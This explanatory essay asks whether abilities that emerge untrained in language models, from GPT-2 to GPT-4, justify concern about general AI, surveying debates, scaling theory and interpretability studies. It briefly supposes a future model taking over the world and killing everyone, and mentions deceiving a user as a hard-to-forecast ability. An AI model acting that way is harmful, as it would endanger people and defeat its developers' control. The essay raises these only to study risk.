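# Does the Unprogrammed Emergence of Human-like Abilities Justify Concern About General AI?

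## What is claimed, and what "not explicitly programmed" means

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of text from the text before it. Since about 2019, language models have learned to converse, translate, write computer code and solve problems without anyone writing rules for these tasks. Some researchers and writers think this is a reason to worry about where the technology is heading, including people who do not claim that general AI (roughly, a system with human competence across nearly all cognitive tasks) exists yet. Others think the worry rests on an exaggeration, and that the abilities are less sudden, less new or less general than they look, or do not lead to general AI.

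The current dispute began in February 2019, when OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2. According to *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI had trained it "simply to predict the next word" in 40 gigabytes of internet text. It could nonetheless answer questions about a passage, summarise an article and translate a little. OpenAI initially withheld the full model, explaining in the same announcement that it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam.

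### How developers make a language model

A person writes the rules of an ordinary program. ELIZA, a chatbot therapist from 1966, worked almost entirely by matching keywords. When a user typed "wife", the program asked about relationships because its programmer had paired the word with that kind of question. Anyone who disliked the reply could look up the rule and change it.

The code behind a language model is of a different kind. Developers first cut text into tokens, which are common words or fragments of words; GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 of them. They then set up a network with a great many parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine how the network turns the tokens so far into a probability for every possible next token. The probability of a whole text of $n$ tokens is the product of these successive predictions, where $s_i$ is the token in position $i$:

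$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i \mid s_1, \dots, s_{i-1})$$

Training lowers the loss, which is the average of $-\log p$ over the text, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the loss on a token is 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of one half, and 4.6 if the model gave it one in a hundred. After each batch of text, the training program works out how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, then moves them all a small step in the direction that lowers it. Developers repeat this over a very large body of text in a stage called pre-training.

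That code contains nothing about translation or arithmetic. People choose the network's design and size, the training text and the training procedure, and training then sets the values of the parameters. GPT-2 has no line of code that puts French adjectives after their nouns.

Most chatbots since then have also gone through post-training, in which developers adjust the parameters again using example answers, human ratings or automatically checked results. Developers still don't write rules of grammar or reasoning by hand, but they can train for a particular behaviour. Chatbots answer a question instead of continuing it with more questions largely because they were trained to. GPT-2, released in 2019, had no post-training, so it is a clearer example than these later chatbots of abilities that developers did not specifically train for.

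### What GPT-2 could do

Radford, Wu and colleagues give the technical details in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that accompanied the announcement. They trained four models of the same design, ranging from 117 million parameters to 1.5 billion in the largest, GPT-2 proper. They collected the training text by following 45 million links that users of Reddit, a discussion site, had voted up, which gave them slightly over 8 million documents. They removed Wikipedia because many standard tests draw on it.

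Then they tested the models on tasks without further training, using only the prompt to indicate the task. To get a French translation, they typed several English sentences, each followed by an equals sign and its French version, and then a new English sentence followed by only an equals sign. To get a summary, they put "TL;DR:" after an article. Researchers now call this in-context learning, in which the model does a new task from instructions or examples in the prompt while its parameters stay the same.

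| Task | GPT-2 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Resolving ambiguous sentences (Winograd Schema Challenge) | 70.7% | earlier best 63.7%, people 92% or more |
| Supplying the last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 63.2% | earlier best 59.2%, people 95% or more |
| Answering questions about a document (CoQA) | 55 F1 | people 89 F1 |
| French to English | 11.5 BLEU | 33.5 for the best system trained without paired translations |
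| English to French | 5 BLEU | slightly worse than swapping word for word from a bilingual word list |
| Summarising news (average ROUGE) | 21.4 | three random sentences 21.0, best system 32.8 |
| Factual questions (Natural Questions) | 4.1% | 30 to 50% for systems that search documents |

F1, BLEU and ROUGE all measure, in different ways, how far the output overlaps with a text that a person wrote.

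Most of these scores are poor, and Radford and colleagues called GPT-2 "far from use-able" in practice. Its summaries barely beat three sentences picked at random. Its reading comprehension matched or beat three of four systems trained on more than 127,000 question-and-answer pairs, but the researchers found that it often relied on simple tricks, such as answering any "who" question with a name from the document. The factual questions were hard for people too. Alec Radford, who had thought himself good at trivia, tried 100 of them under the same conditions and got 14 right, though he credited himself with 17.

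The researchers wrote that GPT-2's translation score surprised them, because they had deliberately filtered out web pages in other languages. Using a language detector, they later found 10 megabytes of French still in the training text, about 500 times less than earlier researchers had typically used for translation without paired examples. Some of it was in English pages that quote a French phrase and then explain it. GPT-2 had apparently learned a little French from text like this and relied on its much better English.

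Verbatim copying from the training text explains little of the model's performance in the table. Radford and colleagues searched that text for eight-token runs from standard test sets and found an average overlap of 3.2%, less than those tests share with their own official training sets. Only one of the 273 Winograd questions appeared in the training text in a context that gave away the answer. However, a search for exact runs would miss a close paraphrase.

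### Alexander's case and Marcus's reply

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist with a widely read blog, took GPT-2 as evidence about intelligence in general. In *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?* (2019) he argued that modelling language necessarily involves modelling the world. Given one sentence about Legolas and Gimli attacking orcs, GPT-2 added Aragorn, Gandalf and the Ring, which the prompt had not mentioned. The details were muddled (there is sometimes one ring and sometimes two), and Alexander compared the result to a dream.

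In his follow-up essay, *GPT-2 as step toward general intelligence* (2019), Alexander responded to people who called the model a mere pattern-matcher. He accepted the label but denied that it settled anything. A careless plagiarist, he argued, copies a sentence, a more careful one changes a few words, and the most careful keeps only the underlying concept and rewrites the rest, which nobody calls plagiarism any more. He thought people who write fantasy novels after reading Tolkien do the same thing, only better. He said GPT-2 already had "faculties", such as counting from one to five or matching a word to its acronym, which were "untaught" because they had emerged from word prediction. He considered reason another faculty that AI systems might acquire.

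He backed this with a thought experiment. Take a text predictor with near-infinite training data and computing power, and prompt it with "P != NP", an unproved conjecture that some problems are easy to check but hard to solve. To predict the next step of any proof very well, the model would probably need something with the same structure as mathematics, or as the brain of a mathematician. It could then produce a proof by predicting each step. This shows that a model isn't necessarily limited just because it only predicts text. It is much weaker evidence about real models, because the argument relies heavily on near-infinite resources, and because the step from excellent prediction to an internal copy of mathematics is only probable.

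The samples also made GPT-2 look more capable than it was, because a reader who skims does not notice the errors. In *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences*, Sarah Constantin went through some of the samples line by line. In a news story about unicorns, she found animals that had one horn in one sentence and four in the next, and a theory that unicorns descend from humans and unicorns.

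Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and the founder of two AI companies, made the fullest case against GPT-2 in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* (2020), an essay for the online magazine The Gradient. He treated the model as a test of a view associated with the philosopher John Locke, that a mind needs hardly any built-in structure and can learn the rest from experience. He agreed with Alexander about how GPT-2's abilities had emerged, but disputed what had emerged. Engineers had not written rules about boats or eclipses, and he counted it among GPT-2's strengths that "essentially all of the behavior emerged from a single algorithm" working on an enormous database.

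Marcus tested GPT-2 by starting passages whose endings depend on keeping track of what has happened. When two trophies were on a table and someone added another, GPT-2 gave the total as five, and when four plates got one cookie each, it gave the total as 24. It completed "I grew up in Athens. I speak fluent" with Greek, which looked like common sense, but it gave Creole for a childhood in Mykonos and English for one in Hamburg. When Marcus gave it the same passage about a man from Delphi several times, with a reminder that Delphi is in Greece, it gave the man's language as Greek, then Latin, then Coptic Arabic. GPT-2 reliably named a language, but only sometimes the right one. Its accuracy was about 20.6% on a pilot benchmark that Marcus had presented in December 2019, though he gave no human score for comparison.

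Marcus regards prediction as one part of comprehension and working out who did what, where and why as the rest. People credit GPT-2 with the rest because its prose is fluent, a mistake known as the ELIZA effect after the 1966 program. He concluded that the experiment in Locke's hypothesis had so far failed and that it was time to consider investing in other approaches. The failures he collected were real and easy to reproduce, but his conclusion about investment also requires that bigger models of the same kind would go on failing.

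Alexander put Marcus's questions to GPT-3, a successor to GPT-2 about a hundred times larger, and reported in *My Bet* (2022) that it answered most of them correctly. It now counted three trophies and four cookies, but it still placed a set of keys left in a pub in the owner's purse. By then critics had begun to suspect that staff were supplying answers. *Is Open AI Cooking the Books on GPT-3?* (2022) described a question that had earlier drawn nonsense from GPT-3 and now drew the same sensible answer every time. If staff had typed in the answers, the improvement would be programming in the old sense. Alexander had tried a similar question of his own beside each of Marcus's, and concluded that nobody had added the answers by hand. His check cannot rule out that post-training on questions of this general type contributed to the improvement. OpenAI had by then released a post-trained version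 of GPT-3, so size need not explain the whole gain.

*Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (Davis and Marcus, 2022) covers 157 tests run on GPT-3 in 2020, which produced 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. Alexander later retried six of the failed prompts on the improved version and got four correct answers and one questionable one. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* (2022), he also describes trying Marcus's questions on a five-year-old, who scored 73% compared with GPT-3's 63%. When GPT-4 came out, a forum post titled *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reported that GPT-4 solved 15 of Marcus's problems on which GPT-3 had failed.

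These retests overstate the progress somewhat. If a model answers erratically, repeating only the questions it got wrong will show improvement even when the model has not changed, and published questions can end up in later training text. Marcus's case had never depended on particular questions. He granted that the chance of a correct answer had gone up since GPT-2, saw no sign that the models had gained "cognitive models of the world", and offered to bet that he and Davis would find plenty of failures in GPT-4 within a day. Alexander declined because he expected them to succeed. He was close to 50-50 on whether scaling up was enough. He objected only to treating a small model's failure as proof about a large one, and the retests support that objection.

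### Five things people mean by "emergent"

Alexander quoted a GPT-2 sample describing the model's own project. It describes a system "without task-specific training data" and then, after "That is", one with "no explicit rules for producing text". Constantin correctly pointed out that these are different claims. Engineers had for years trained translation systems on millions of paired sentences, and those systems had plenty of task-specific data but no hand-written rules of grammar. People shift between meanings in the same way when they call an ability emergent, a word with at least five meanings. GPT-2's French is a good case for testing them.

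In its weakest sense, "not explicitly programmed" means that nobody wrote the ability by hand. GPT-2's French meets this definition, but so does nearly everything a neural network does, including sorting photographs of cats, which worries few people.

An ability can also fall outside the stated training target. OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict text and did not ask for translation. But Radford and colleagues pointed out that wherever a document contains a sentence and its French version, a perfect predictor has to translate. Translation was therefore implicitly part of the target. Post-training makes this sense even harder to apply to later models, because developers also train them directly on tasks they care about.

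Often "emergent" just means that nobody predicted the ability, but researchers did predict some of these abilities. Radford and colleagues had speculated that a large enough model would begin to perform tasks it saw demonstrated in text. They did not expect it to learn French, because they had tried to remove French from its training text. After GPT-3 appeared, Gwern Branwen drew a more alarming lesson from its "unpredicted meta-learning" (called in-context learning above). He argued in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that AI researchers had no coherent model of how progress happens, and so no idea which achievement should worry them.

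"Emergent" can also mean that an ability appears suddenly. In a widely used definition, Wei and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. The GPT-2 results give little support for emergence in this sense. Radford and colleagues described improvement across their tasks as log-linear, meaning that scores rose by roughly the same amount each time the model's size was multiplied by a given factor. On factual questions, though, the smallest model did no better than the 1.0% achieved by a trivial guessing rule, while the largest reached 4.1%. Someone who compared only those two models might well say that an ability had appeared.

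The strongest sense of "not explicitly programmed" requires that the ability be absent from the training data. GPT-2's French does not meet this requirement, because its training data included French.

An objection can therefore be correct but address the wrong claim. A critic who finds the French in the training text refutes the claim that the ability is new, but not the claim that the developers did not foresee it. People like Branwen worry about that lack of foresight.

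### The argument for concern, step by step

No single author owns the argument. Put in order, with the objection that each step attracts, it goes like this:

1. Training on text produces abilities that no person wrote. *Objection:* people did supply them at one remove, since human authors wrote the text and developers selected it.
2. At least some of these abilities are real, in that they carry over to new cases. *Objection:* the fluency hides a lack of understanding, and the abilities break when someone rewords the question. Most of Marcus's examples belong here.
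3. Larger models and further training bring more abilities, and developers cannot list them beforehand. *Objection:* progress is smooth and predictable if one measures it properly.
4. More development along these lines may therefore reach general AI. *Objection:* something essential, such as a model of the world, will not come out of more text.
5. Developers who neither write the abilities nor foresee them cannot specify what they get, and this covers unwanted behaviour as well as skills. *Objection:* post-training, and testing before release, give them control enough.
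6. Either prospect is serious enough to justify concern now. *Objection:* most new technologies surprise their makers, and ordinary caution has usually been sufficient.

Steps 4 and 5 are two different conclusions, and much of the public quarrel comes from treating them as one.

The claim that general AI may be reachable this way is a forecast, and its plausibility depends partly on how general AI is defined. OpenAI's charter describes it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The AI researcher François Chollet counts a system as general if it can efficiently learn new skills that its training did not cover. The definition at the start of this section, roughly human competence across nearly all cognitive tasks, is broader than OpenAI's and does not depend on how the system acquired its competence. If a model trained on enormous records of office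 work could do most office jobs, it might satisfy much of OpenAI's definition but fall far short of Chollet's.

The claim that developers cannot specify what they get does not depend on a forecast about general AI. Alexander made the point with a grim joke in which a future GPT takes over the world and kills everyone, and alien archaeologists later establish that it was only pattern-matching to Caesar and Alexander the Great and never showed true intelligence. Its lack of true intelligence would make no difference to the people it killed. In a much milder example, GPT-2's developers tried to keep French out of the model, but it ended up with some anyway, and they found out only when they tested for it.

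## How training on prediction could produce many abilities

GPT-2 picked up some French because knowing French lowered its loss on the few pages that contained any. The same pressure applies to everything else people write about. To predict the next word in a conversation between two physicists, a model needs some physics, and to continue "2534 + 7261 =" it needs to add. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives both examples and points out that memorising sums becomes very inefficient once the numbers get long. There are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers, but adding digit by digit and carrying works for all of them.

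When a language model misunderstands text, its prediction loss rises by a measurable amount. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) illustrates this with a sentence by the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Readers can tell that "they" means the councilmen because they know something about councilmen and demonstrations. If the text continues with a question about who feared violence, a reader is certain of the answer, but language models of around 2016 gave the two groups about equal probability, which adds 0.69 to the loss. Ordinary text rarely contains such a question, but a model that misreads "they" will often predict the following sentences badly too.

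Most of a model's loss is not of this kind. Nobody can predict exactly which word a writer will choose, so even a perfect model would have some loss left. Arora and Goyal use a formula that describes the Chinchilla family of language models, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens:

$$L = 1.61 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

They treat 1.61 as the unavoidable part of the loss and call the rest excess loss. By this formula, a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens has a loss of 2.50, and a model with ten times as many of each has a loss of 2.05. The total loss drops by only 18%, but the excess loss halves, from 0.89 to 0.44.

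Lower loss doesn't guarantee that a model has learned anything we would call a skill, because shortcuts also lower loss. GPT-2, for example, often answered "who" questions with any name from the document. A theory of how lower loss leads to skills therefore needs further assumptions.

### How skills might combine

Arora and Goyal begin with a long list of skills, such as working out what a pronoun refers to, and an enormous collection of passages. They assume that understanding a passage takes $k$ skills drawn at random from the list. They measure a model's competence at a skill as the fraction of passages requiring that skill for which the model can answer multiple-choice questions. They don't define what a skill is or what it means to combine two skills.

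They also assume that the model's excess loss falls with scale roughly as in the formula above, which lets them skip the difficult question of how training works. Their other assumption about the model is that its loss on the multiple-choice questions stays within a factor of about 1.1 of its excess loss on ordinary text. This is hard to check, because measuring excess loss requires knowing how unpredictable human writing is. Some skills are also hard to test this way. Arora and Goyal admit that a multiple-choice question about irony reveals the joke. *Skill Neologisms* (2026), which builds on their framework, still lists as a key assumption that closed questions can test skills.

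Now suppose a model fails on 10% of passages. It would be nice to conclude that it fails about 10% of the time on each skill, but the failures could be concentrated on particular skills, and nobody knows which. This is where the random mixing matters. Failures can pile up on a few skills. For them to pile up on many skills at once, there would have to be more passages combining those particular skills than random mixing supplies. Let $\theta$ be the share of passages the model fails, and let a share $\alpha$ of the skills be exceptions. Then every other skill fails on at most $\beta\theta$ of its passages, provided that

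$$k\theta\left[\alpha\beta\log\beta + (1-\alpha\beta)\log\frac{1-\alpha\beta}{1-\alpha}\right] > H(\theta)$$

where $H(\theta) = -\theta\log\theta-(1-\theta)\log(1-\theta)$. With 10% failures, eight skills per passage and a fifth of the skills as exceptions, $\beta$ comes out at about 3.1. At least 80% of skills therefore fail on no more than about 31% of their passages. That is a worst-case guarantee, and the true figure could be much better. If the model improves until it fails on only 5% of passages, the guarantee for the same 80% of skills tightens to about 17%.

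To extend the argument to combinations of skills, Arora and Goyal join the passages in pairs and count a pair as a failure if the model fails on either half. A model that fails on 5% of single passages fails on at most 10% of the pairs. Each joined passage uses sixteen skills, which can be grouped into eight pairs. The earlier inequality then applies to pairs of skills, with the same numbers: for at least 80% of skill pairs, the model fails on no more than about 31% of the joined passages that use them. Halving the failure rate therefore brings pairs of skills up to the level single skills had reached before. Since excess loss roughly halves with each tenfold increase in scale, a model ten times larger should handle pairs, one a hundred times larger should handle groups of four, and one a thousand times larger should handle groups of eight.

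The number of possible combinations grows much faster than any training text. From a list of 1,000 skills, the number of ways to choose five is

$$\binom{1000}{5} = \frac{1000 \times 999 \times 998 \times 997 \times 996}{120} \approx 8.25 \text{ trillion}$$

In *Skill-Mix*, Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) use this kind of count to argue that a model which can produce most combinations must have learned to produce some that were not in its training text. A training text of 10 trillion tokens contains roughly 170 billion passages of 60 tokens, or about three sentences each. If each passage showed a single set of five skills, the whole text would cover only 2% of the possible sets.

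This count is weaker than it looks, though, because it depends on how many skills each passage uses. If a passage uses ten, it contains 252 different sets of five, and the same training text has room for all 8.25 trillion sets. Arora and Goyal give an example with a much bigger margin. They consider 10,000 skills in groups of eight, which makes about $2.5 \times 10^{27}$ groups, and a training text of $10^{13}$ tokens. That text is too short to hold every group under any plausible way of counting passages.

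The joining step has a more serious weakness. Arora and Goyal keep the questions from the original passages and add no new ones, so a model can get credit for a pair of skills by using one in a passage about cooking and the other in an unrelated passage about tax law. Combining skills usually means using them together on one problem, and the proof doesn't show that models can do this. It also covers only passages of the same kind as the training text, so it doesn't show what happens in unfamiliar situations.

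### Testing combinations directly

Yu and colleagues, including Arora and Goyal, picked several skills and a topic at random and asked models to write a few sentences that illustrated all of them. In one test, GPT-4 had to write about dueling using a metaphor, a self-serving bias, a statistical syllogism and some common-knowledge physics. It wrote about a duelist who is as sure to win as an object is to fall, and who could lose only because of an uneven battlefield. It used four sentences when the limit was three, but fixed this when asked to check. The researchers themselves needed more than seven minutes on average to answer a question with four skills.

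Most models in 2023 struggled to combine even three skills, but GPT-4 did reasonably well with five. Yu and colleagues estimated that at least a third of GPT-4's successes with five skills, and more than half with six, used a mix of skills and topic that was absent from its training text. They had to estimate because OpenAI had not released that text. Their list of 101 skills and 100 topics allows about 7.9 billion combinations of five skills and a topic, far fewer than the trillions in the theoretical count. Language models did the grading, and people checked samples.

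Later experiments suggest that the ability to combine skills is real but patchy. *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024) describes two smaller models fine-tuned on examples of combined skills. For questions that combined five skills, it treats full marks on more than 11% as a sign of novelty. Both models got full marks on more than 15% when the skills came from their fine-tuning examples, but neither reached 11% when the skills had been left out of those examples. In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested open models on tasks that combined simpler tasks demonstrated in the prompt. The demonstrations sometimes made the models perform worse, because the models generally had trouble recognising which skill belonged where.

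Post-training can add a lot to what a model learns from prediction. In the number puzzle Countdown, a player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) reports training a model of 1.5 billion parameters by trial and error on puzzles with three and four numbers. With 32 attempts per puzzle, the model solved nearly 70% of puzzles with five numbers and around 40% with six. It also recovered a family of formulas, such as A/B+C and its extensions, that the researchers had removed from training. This is decent evidence that a model can combine known operations in new ways. However, the researchers had trained it to solve Countdown, so prediction alone doesn't explain the result.

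### Skills as discrete units

In the account above, competence at a skill is a percentage, but Michaud and colleagues assume that a model either has a skill or lacks it. They call each indivisible fact or procedure a quantum (plural quanta). They also assume that models learn the most useful quanta first, and that usefulness follows a power law, so the $k$-th most useful quantum helps on a fraction of the text proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$.

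A smooth curve follows from these assumptions. Each quantum lowers the loss from $b$ to $a$ on the text where it applies. After a model has learned the first $n$ of them, the avoidable loss comes from all the rarer ones it still lacks, and adding those up gives

$$L_n \approx a + \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}$$

where $\zeta(\alpha+1)$ is a constant that makes the frequencies add up to one. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, then $n$ is proportional to the model's size, and excess loss falls as a power of size. The total falls smoothly because it averages over thousands of small jumps.

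Michaud and colleagues first tested this on data they had designed to fit the assumptions. They trained small networks on 500 puzzles. In each puzzle, the network had to decide whether the sum of three particular bits out of 100 was odd or even. Some puzzles came up far more often than others, and the networks usually solved the more frequent ones first. A network made no progress on any single puzzle for a while and then solved it abruptly, while the average loss fell smoothly. So the mechanism can work, at least when the data have the right structure.

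The results were messier for real text, which the team examined using Pythia, a suite of open language models that the research group EleutherAI released for this kind of study. The average loss of six of the models followed a power law with an exponent of 0.083, and the team left out a seventh, the largest, because it didn't fit. At that exponent, halving the loss would take about 4,200 times as many parameters. Arora and Goyal first subtract a floor of 1.61 from the loss, then assume that the remainder halves with every tenfold increase in model size and data. Any claim about how quickly scaling brings new skills depends heavily on which of these two scaling rates it uses.

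On most individual tokens, the Pythia models improved at several sizes rather than in one jump. Michaud and colleagues say this is because most tokens depend on several quanta at once, much as many genes affect a person's height. This might be true, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because a sudden improvement can be attributed to one quantum and a gradual one to many. Michaud and colleagues call discreteness "probably our riskiest assumption" and concede that a smooth process might be the simpler explanation.

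They also looked for quanta directly in the smallest Pythia model. They took 10,000 tokens that the model predicted confidently and correctly, and grouped those whose predictions depended on its parameters in a similar way. Many of the groups made sense, including one for continuing a sequence of numbers. The theory predicts that group sizes should fall off with a slope of -1.08, and the measured slope was -1.24. The difference is within the uncertainty, which was at least 0.2, but many other theories would also pass such a loose test.

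Researchers still use the idea. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the idea predicts the effect of model size well but usually underestimates the effect of longer training. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) extends it to developers who are running out of new text, arguing that training on the same text again doesn't supply new rare skills.

If something like this is right, new abilities are less mysterious than Branwen feared when he wrote about GPT-3. Michaud and colleagues suggest that one could forecast an ability by estimating how often it would help to predict the training text. That might be possible for adding numbers, but it is much harder to see how to do it for an ability like deceiving a user, and their experiments don't attempt anything like that.

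### What changes inside a model when an ability appears

GPT-2 and most later language models are transformers, networks that use attention heads to move information between tokens. For each token, an attention head gives a weight to that token and every earlier one, with the weights adding up to one. It then passes along information mainly from the tokens with the largest weights. One head might always give the most weight to the previous token, and another to an earlier occurrence of the same word. Nobody assigns these roles, and early in training a head often spreads its weight roughly evenly across the tokens.

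Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tried to observe heads as they acquired such jobs. They used Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. For each size, they had ten training runs that differed only in the seed (the random starting point), with 154 checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from each run.

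Their simplest task was repetition. The model is given a sequence that ends in 9, then the same sequence again up to 8, and must predict the 9. At the smaller sizes, models trained from some random seeds learned this and others never did. At 160 million and 410 million parameters, the models learned it with all ten seeds, and larger models learned it earlier on average. In a typical run, the probability the model gave the right answer stayed close to zero for a long time, then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. Two attention heads changed in the same interval. Both had spread their attention almost evenly before, but afterwards one attended to the previous token and the other to the token to copy.

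Things that happen together needn't cause each other, so Baherwani and colleagues ran a further test:

1. They took two neighbouring checkpoints, one from just before the jump and one from just after it.
2. They gave the later model the prompt and recorded where each head was looking.
3. They gave the earlier model the same prompt, forced one head at a time to look where its later version had looked, and noted how much the probability of the right answer rose.
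4. They picked the 16 heads with the largest effect and forced them all together.

The earlier model then performed almost as well as the later one, even though nothing in it had changed except where those heads attended. It apparently already had most of what it needed to repeat a sequence, and those heads were just attending to the wrong positions.

This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but the researchers selected those 16 heads because they raised the probability on that prompt, so some improvement was bound to follow. The case is stronger because selecting heads with different repetition prompts produced overlapping sets. In the 410-million-parameter models, the average overlap was 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.05 for heads chosen at random, although in one seed it was barely above chance. The pattern also held for three other tasks. In one, the model has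 to predict that John is giving something to Mary, not himself. One head went from putting much of its weight on "John" before the jump to putting most of it on "Mary" afterwards.

Baherwani and colleagues then built artificial tasks in which they knew the correct attention pattern. In one, each output bit depended on 8 of 16 input bits, and a model made almost no progress in 10,000 training steps. When they nudged its attention heads towards the right bits, it learned the task in under 1,000 steps. A network without attention learned a similar task about ten times faster than a transformer. The long wait before an ability appears is therefore partly due to the design of transformers, and a different design could change how long it lasts.

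A sudden jump in performance can also follow gradual changes inside a model. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes models that gradually build up useful internal features while their performance stays poor, then suddenly master the whole task. Someone who tracked only the scores would miss this build-up, but the right tools might make it possible to predict the ability before it appears.

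The variation between random seeds matters most for the argument about concern, because two developers could follow the same training recipe with the same data and end up with models that have different abilities. Benchmark scores also vary between seeds, which is a separate question from what happens inside the attention heads.

### Games, maps and world models

Marcus complained that GPT-2 had no internal model of the situations it described. The most cited evidence that training on prediction can produce such a model comes from the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, only on lists of legal moves, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. They could then read the state of the board from the model's internal activity. When they edited that activity to flip a disc, the model's predicted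 moves changed to suit the edited board.

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, accept that this is a possible case of a compressed internal model, but they have two doubts. The first is that a later study claimed the supposed board was closer to a large "bag of heuristics", many separate rules that each work in particular positions. The second is that they consider the evidence that the network uses its board to choose moves weak. The editing experiment does seem to be some evidence that it does, since editing a board that played no part in the predictions would not change them. But the result is also compatible with a messy set of separate rules that happens to track the board quite well.

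*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Keyon Vafa and colleagues, 2024) describes a clear example of such a patchwork. The researchers trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York City. The models nearly always proposed a legal next turn, so an ordinary test would have suggested that they knew the streets. But when the researchers reconstructed the map implied by the models' answers, it contained streets that don't exist, some running in physically impossible directions. The models also performed much worse when the researchers forced them to take detours.

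So a model can predict very well with an incoherent picture of what it is predicting. Krakauer and colleagues call next-token prediction a fragile measure of whether a model has recovered an accurate world model. It would be rash to assume that a model trained on ordinary text resembles either the Othello model or the taxi model throughout. It might have a decent model of chess, a poor one of Manhattan and something in between for family relationships. The taxi result should worry people who rely on such systems more than it reassures them, because the models looked competent until they had to route around a closed road.

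### How far the small models can take us

The largest model that Baherwani and colleagues studied has about a quarter as many parameters as GPT-2. They say that the tasks were elementary and that more sophisticated abilities in larger models remain an open question. Michaud and colleagues found their groups of skills in a far smaller model. Othello-GPT learned only from a board game with 64 squares and fixed rules. None of these models has the post-training that shapes current chatbots.

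Some of these findings probably carry over to large language models, which are also transformers and also learn by prediction. It would be strange if attention patterns stopped mattering above a billion parameters. The role of chance is harder to extrapolate. Larger models learned the simple tasks more reliably, so a modern model will almost certainly be able to repeat a sequence whatever its random seed. Chance may still affect whether a model learns tasks that are difficult for its size, or its effect may fade. Finding out would require training the same very large model about ten times with different seeds, which is extremely expensive.

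Researchers can look inside large models directly, but what they find there is more complicated, and an explanation as simple as two heads that copy a 9 may be the exception. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that by mid-2024 researchers could extract recognisable features from models with billions of parameters. They still think that methods for explaining models have lagged behind what the models can do, and write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". In a study that Krakauer and colleagues quote, the AI company Anthropic described "massive complexity" behind a model's answers even in relatively simple contexts.

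### Is it emergence, and is it intelligence?

Krakauer and colleagues think that AI researchers use the word "emergence" too loosely. In the study of complex systems, a property emerges when a simpler description of the system can still predict what it will do. For example, an engineer can work with the pressure and flow of water and ignore the individual molecules. A surprising ability or a sudden improvement isn't enough to meet this definition. A computer program that works only once its last line is written also improves suddenly, but we wouldn't call that emergence. They suggest that language models may have been "programmed", with the training text acting as the program.

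The philosopher Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, takes the opposite side. He argues that in a network that recognises cats, the ability is spread over all the parameters. One can know exactly what each artificial neuron does and still be unable in practice to predict what the network will be able to do. He also cites an experiment in which changing a single starting parameter by about one part in ten billion altered the outcome of training as much as starting again from completely random values. He therefore groups neural networks with the weather and other complex natural systems.

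Both sides accept that nobody programmed the ability and that it is hard to trace. Havlík takes the lack of a simple explanation as a sign of emergence, while Krakauer and colleagues won't call an ability emergent until somebody finds such an explanation. The result on repetition comes close to meeting their standard, since "one head finds the previous token and another copies" is a short description that predicts behaviour. But it covers one tiny ability in some very small models, and nobody has a comparable account of translation or writing code.

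Their other objection matters more for general AI. Krakauer and colleagues distinguish emergent capability from emergent intelligence, by which they mean solving a broad range of problems with a few compact ideas that can be adapted to new cases. A pocket calculator is highly capable at arithmetic but not intelligent. A gifted mathematician, they say, does "more with less" by recognizing the same idea in different places, rather than by working like a collection of calculators. She even tends to be rather bad at sums. They believe language models have so far shown capability at best, because training towards endless benchmarks rewards adding ever more capability.

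This is a fair challenge to anyone who treats a long list of abilities as proof of general intelligence. But it gives little reason to think such a system's abilities would be limited, and they expect many of these capabilities to exceed human ones, as calculators do at arithmetic. A large enough collection of capabilities might meet OpenAI's definition of general AI without the economy of thought they admire.

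### Is human-like ability too hard to learn?

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, Iris van Rooij and colleagues (2024) make the bolder claim that nobody can feasibly produce human-like cognition by training a machine on human data, and they offer a mathematical proof. They imagine an engineer who can use any learning method and has perfect access to examples of how people behave in different situations. She has to find a program of limited size that behaves as a person might, but it only needs to beat random guessing by more than a negligible margin.

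The proof works by reduction, a standard way to show that one problem is at least as hard as another. Van Rooij and colleagues show that if the engineer had an efficient method that always worked, she could use it to solve a class of problems for which nearly all computer scientists believe no efficient method exists. (This belief is closely related to the "P != NP" conjecture in Alexander's thought experiment.) If the belief is correct, she has no such method. As situations get more complex, the resources she needs would soon exceed anything available, and they would grow too fast for added computing power to keep up.

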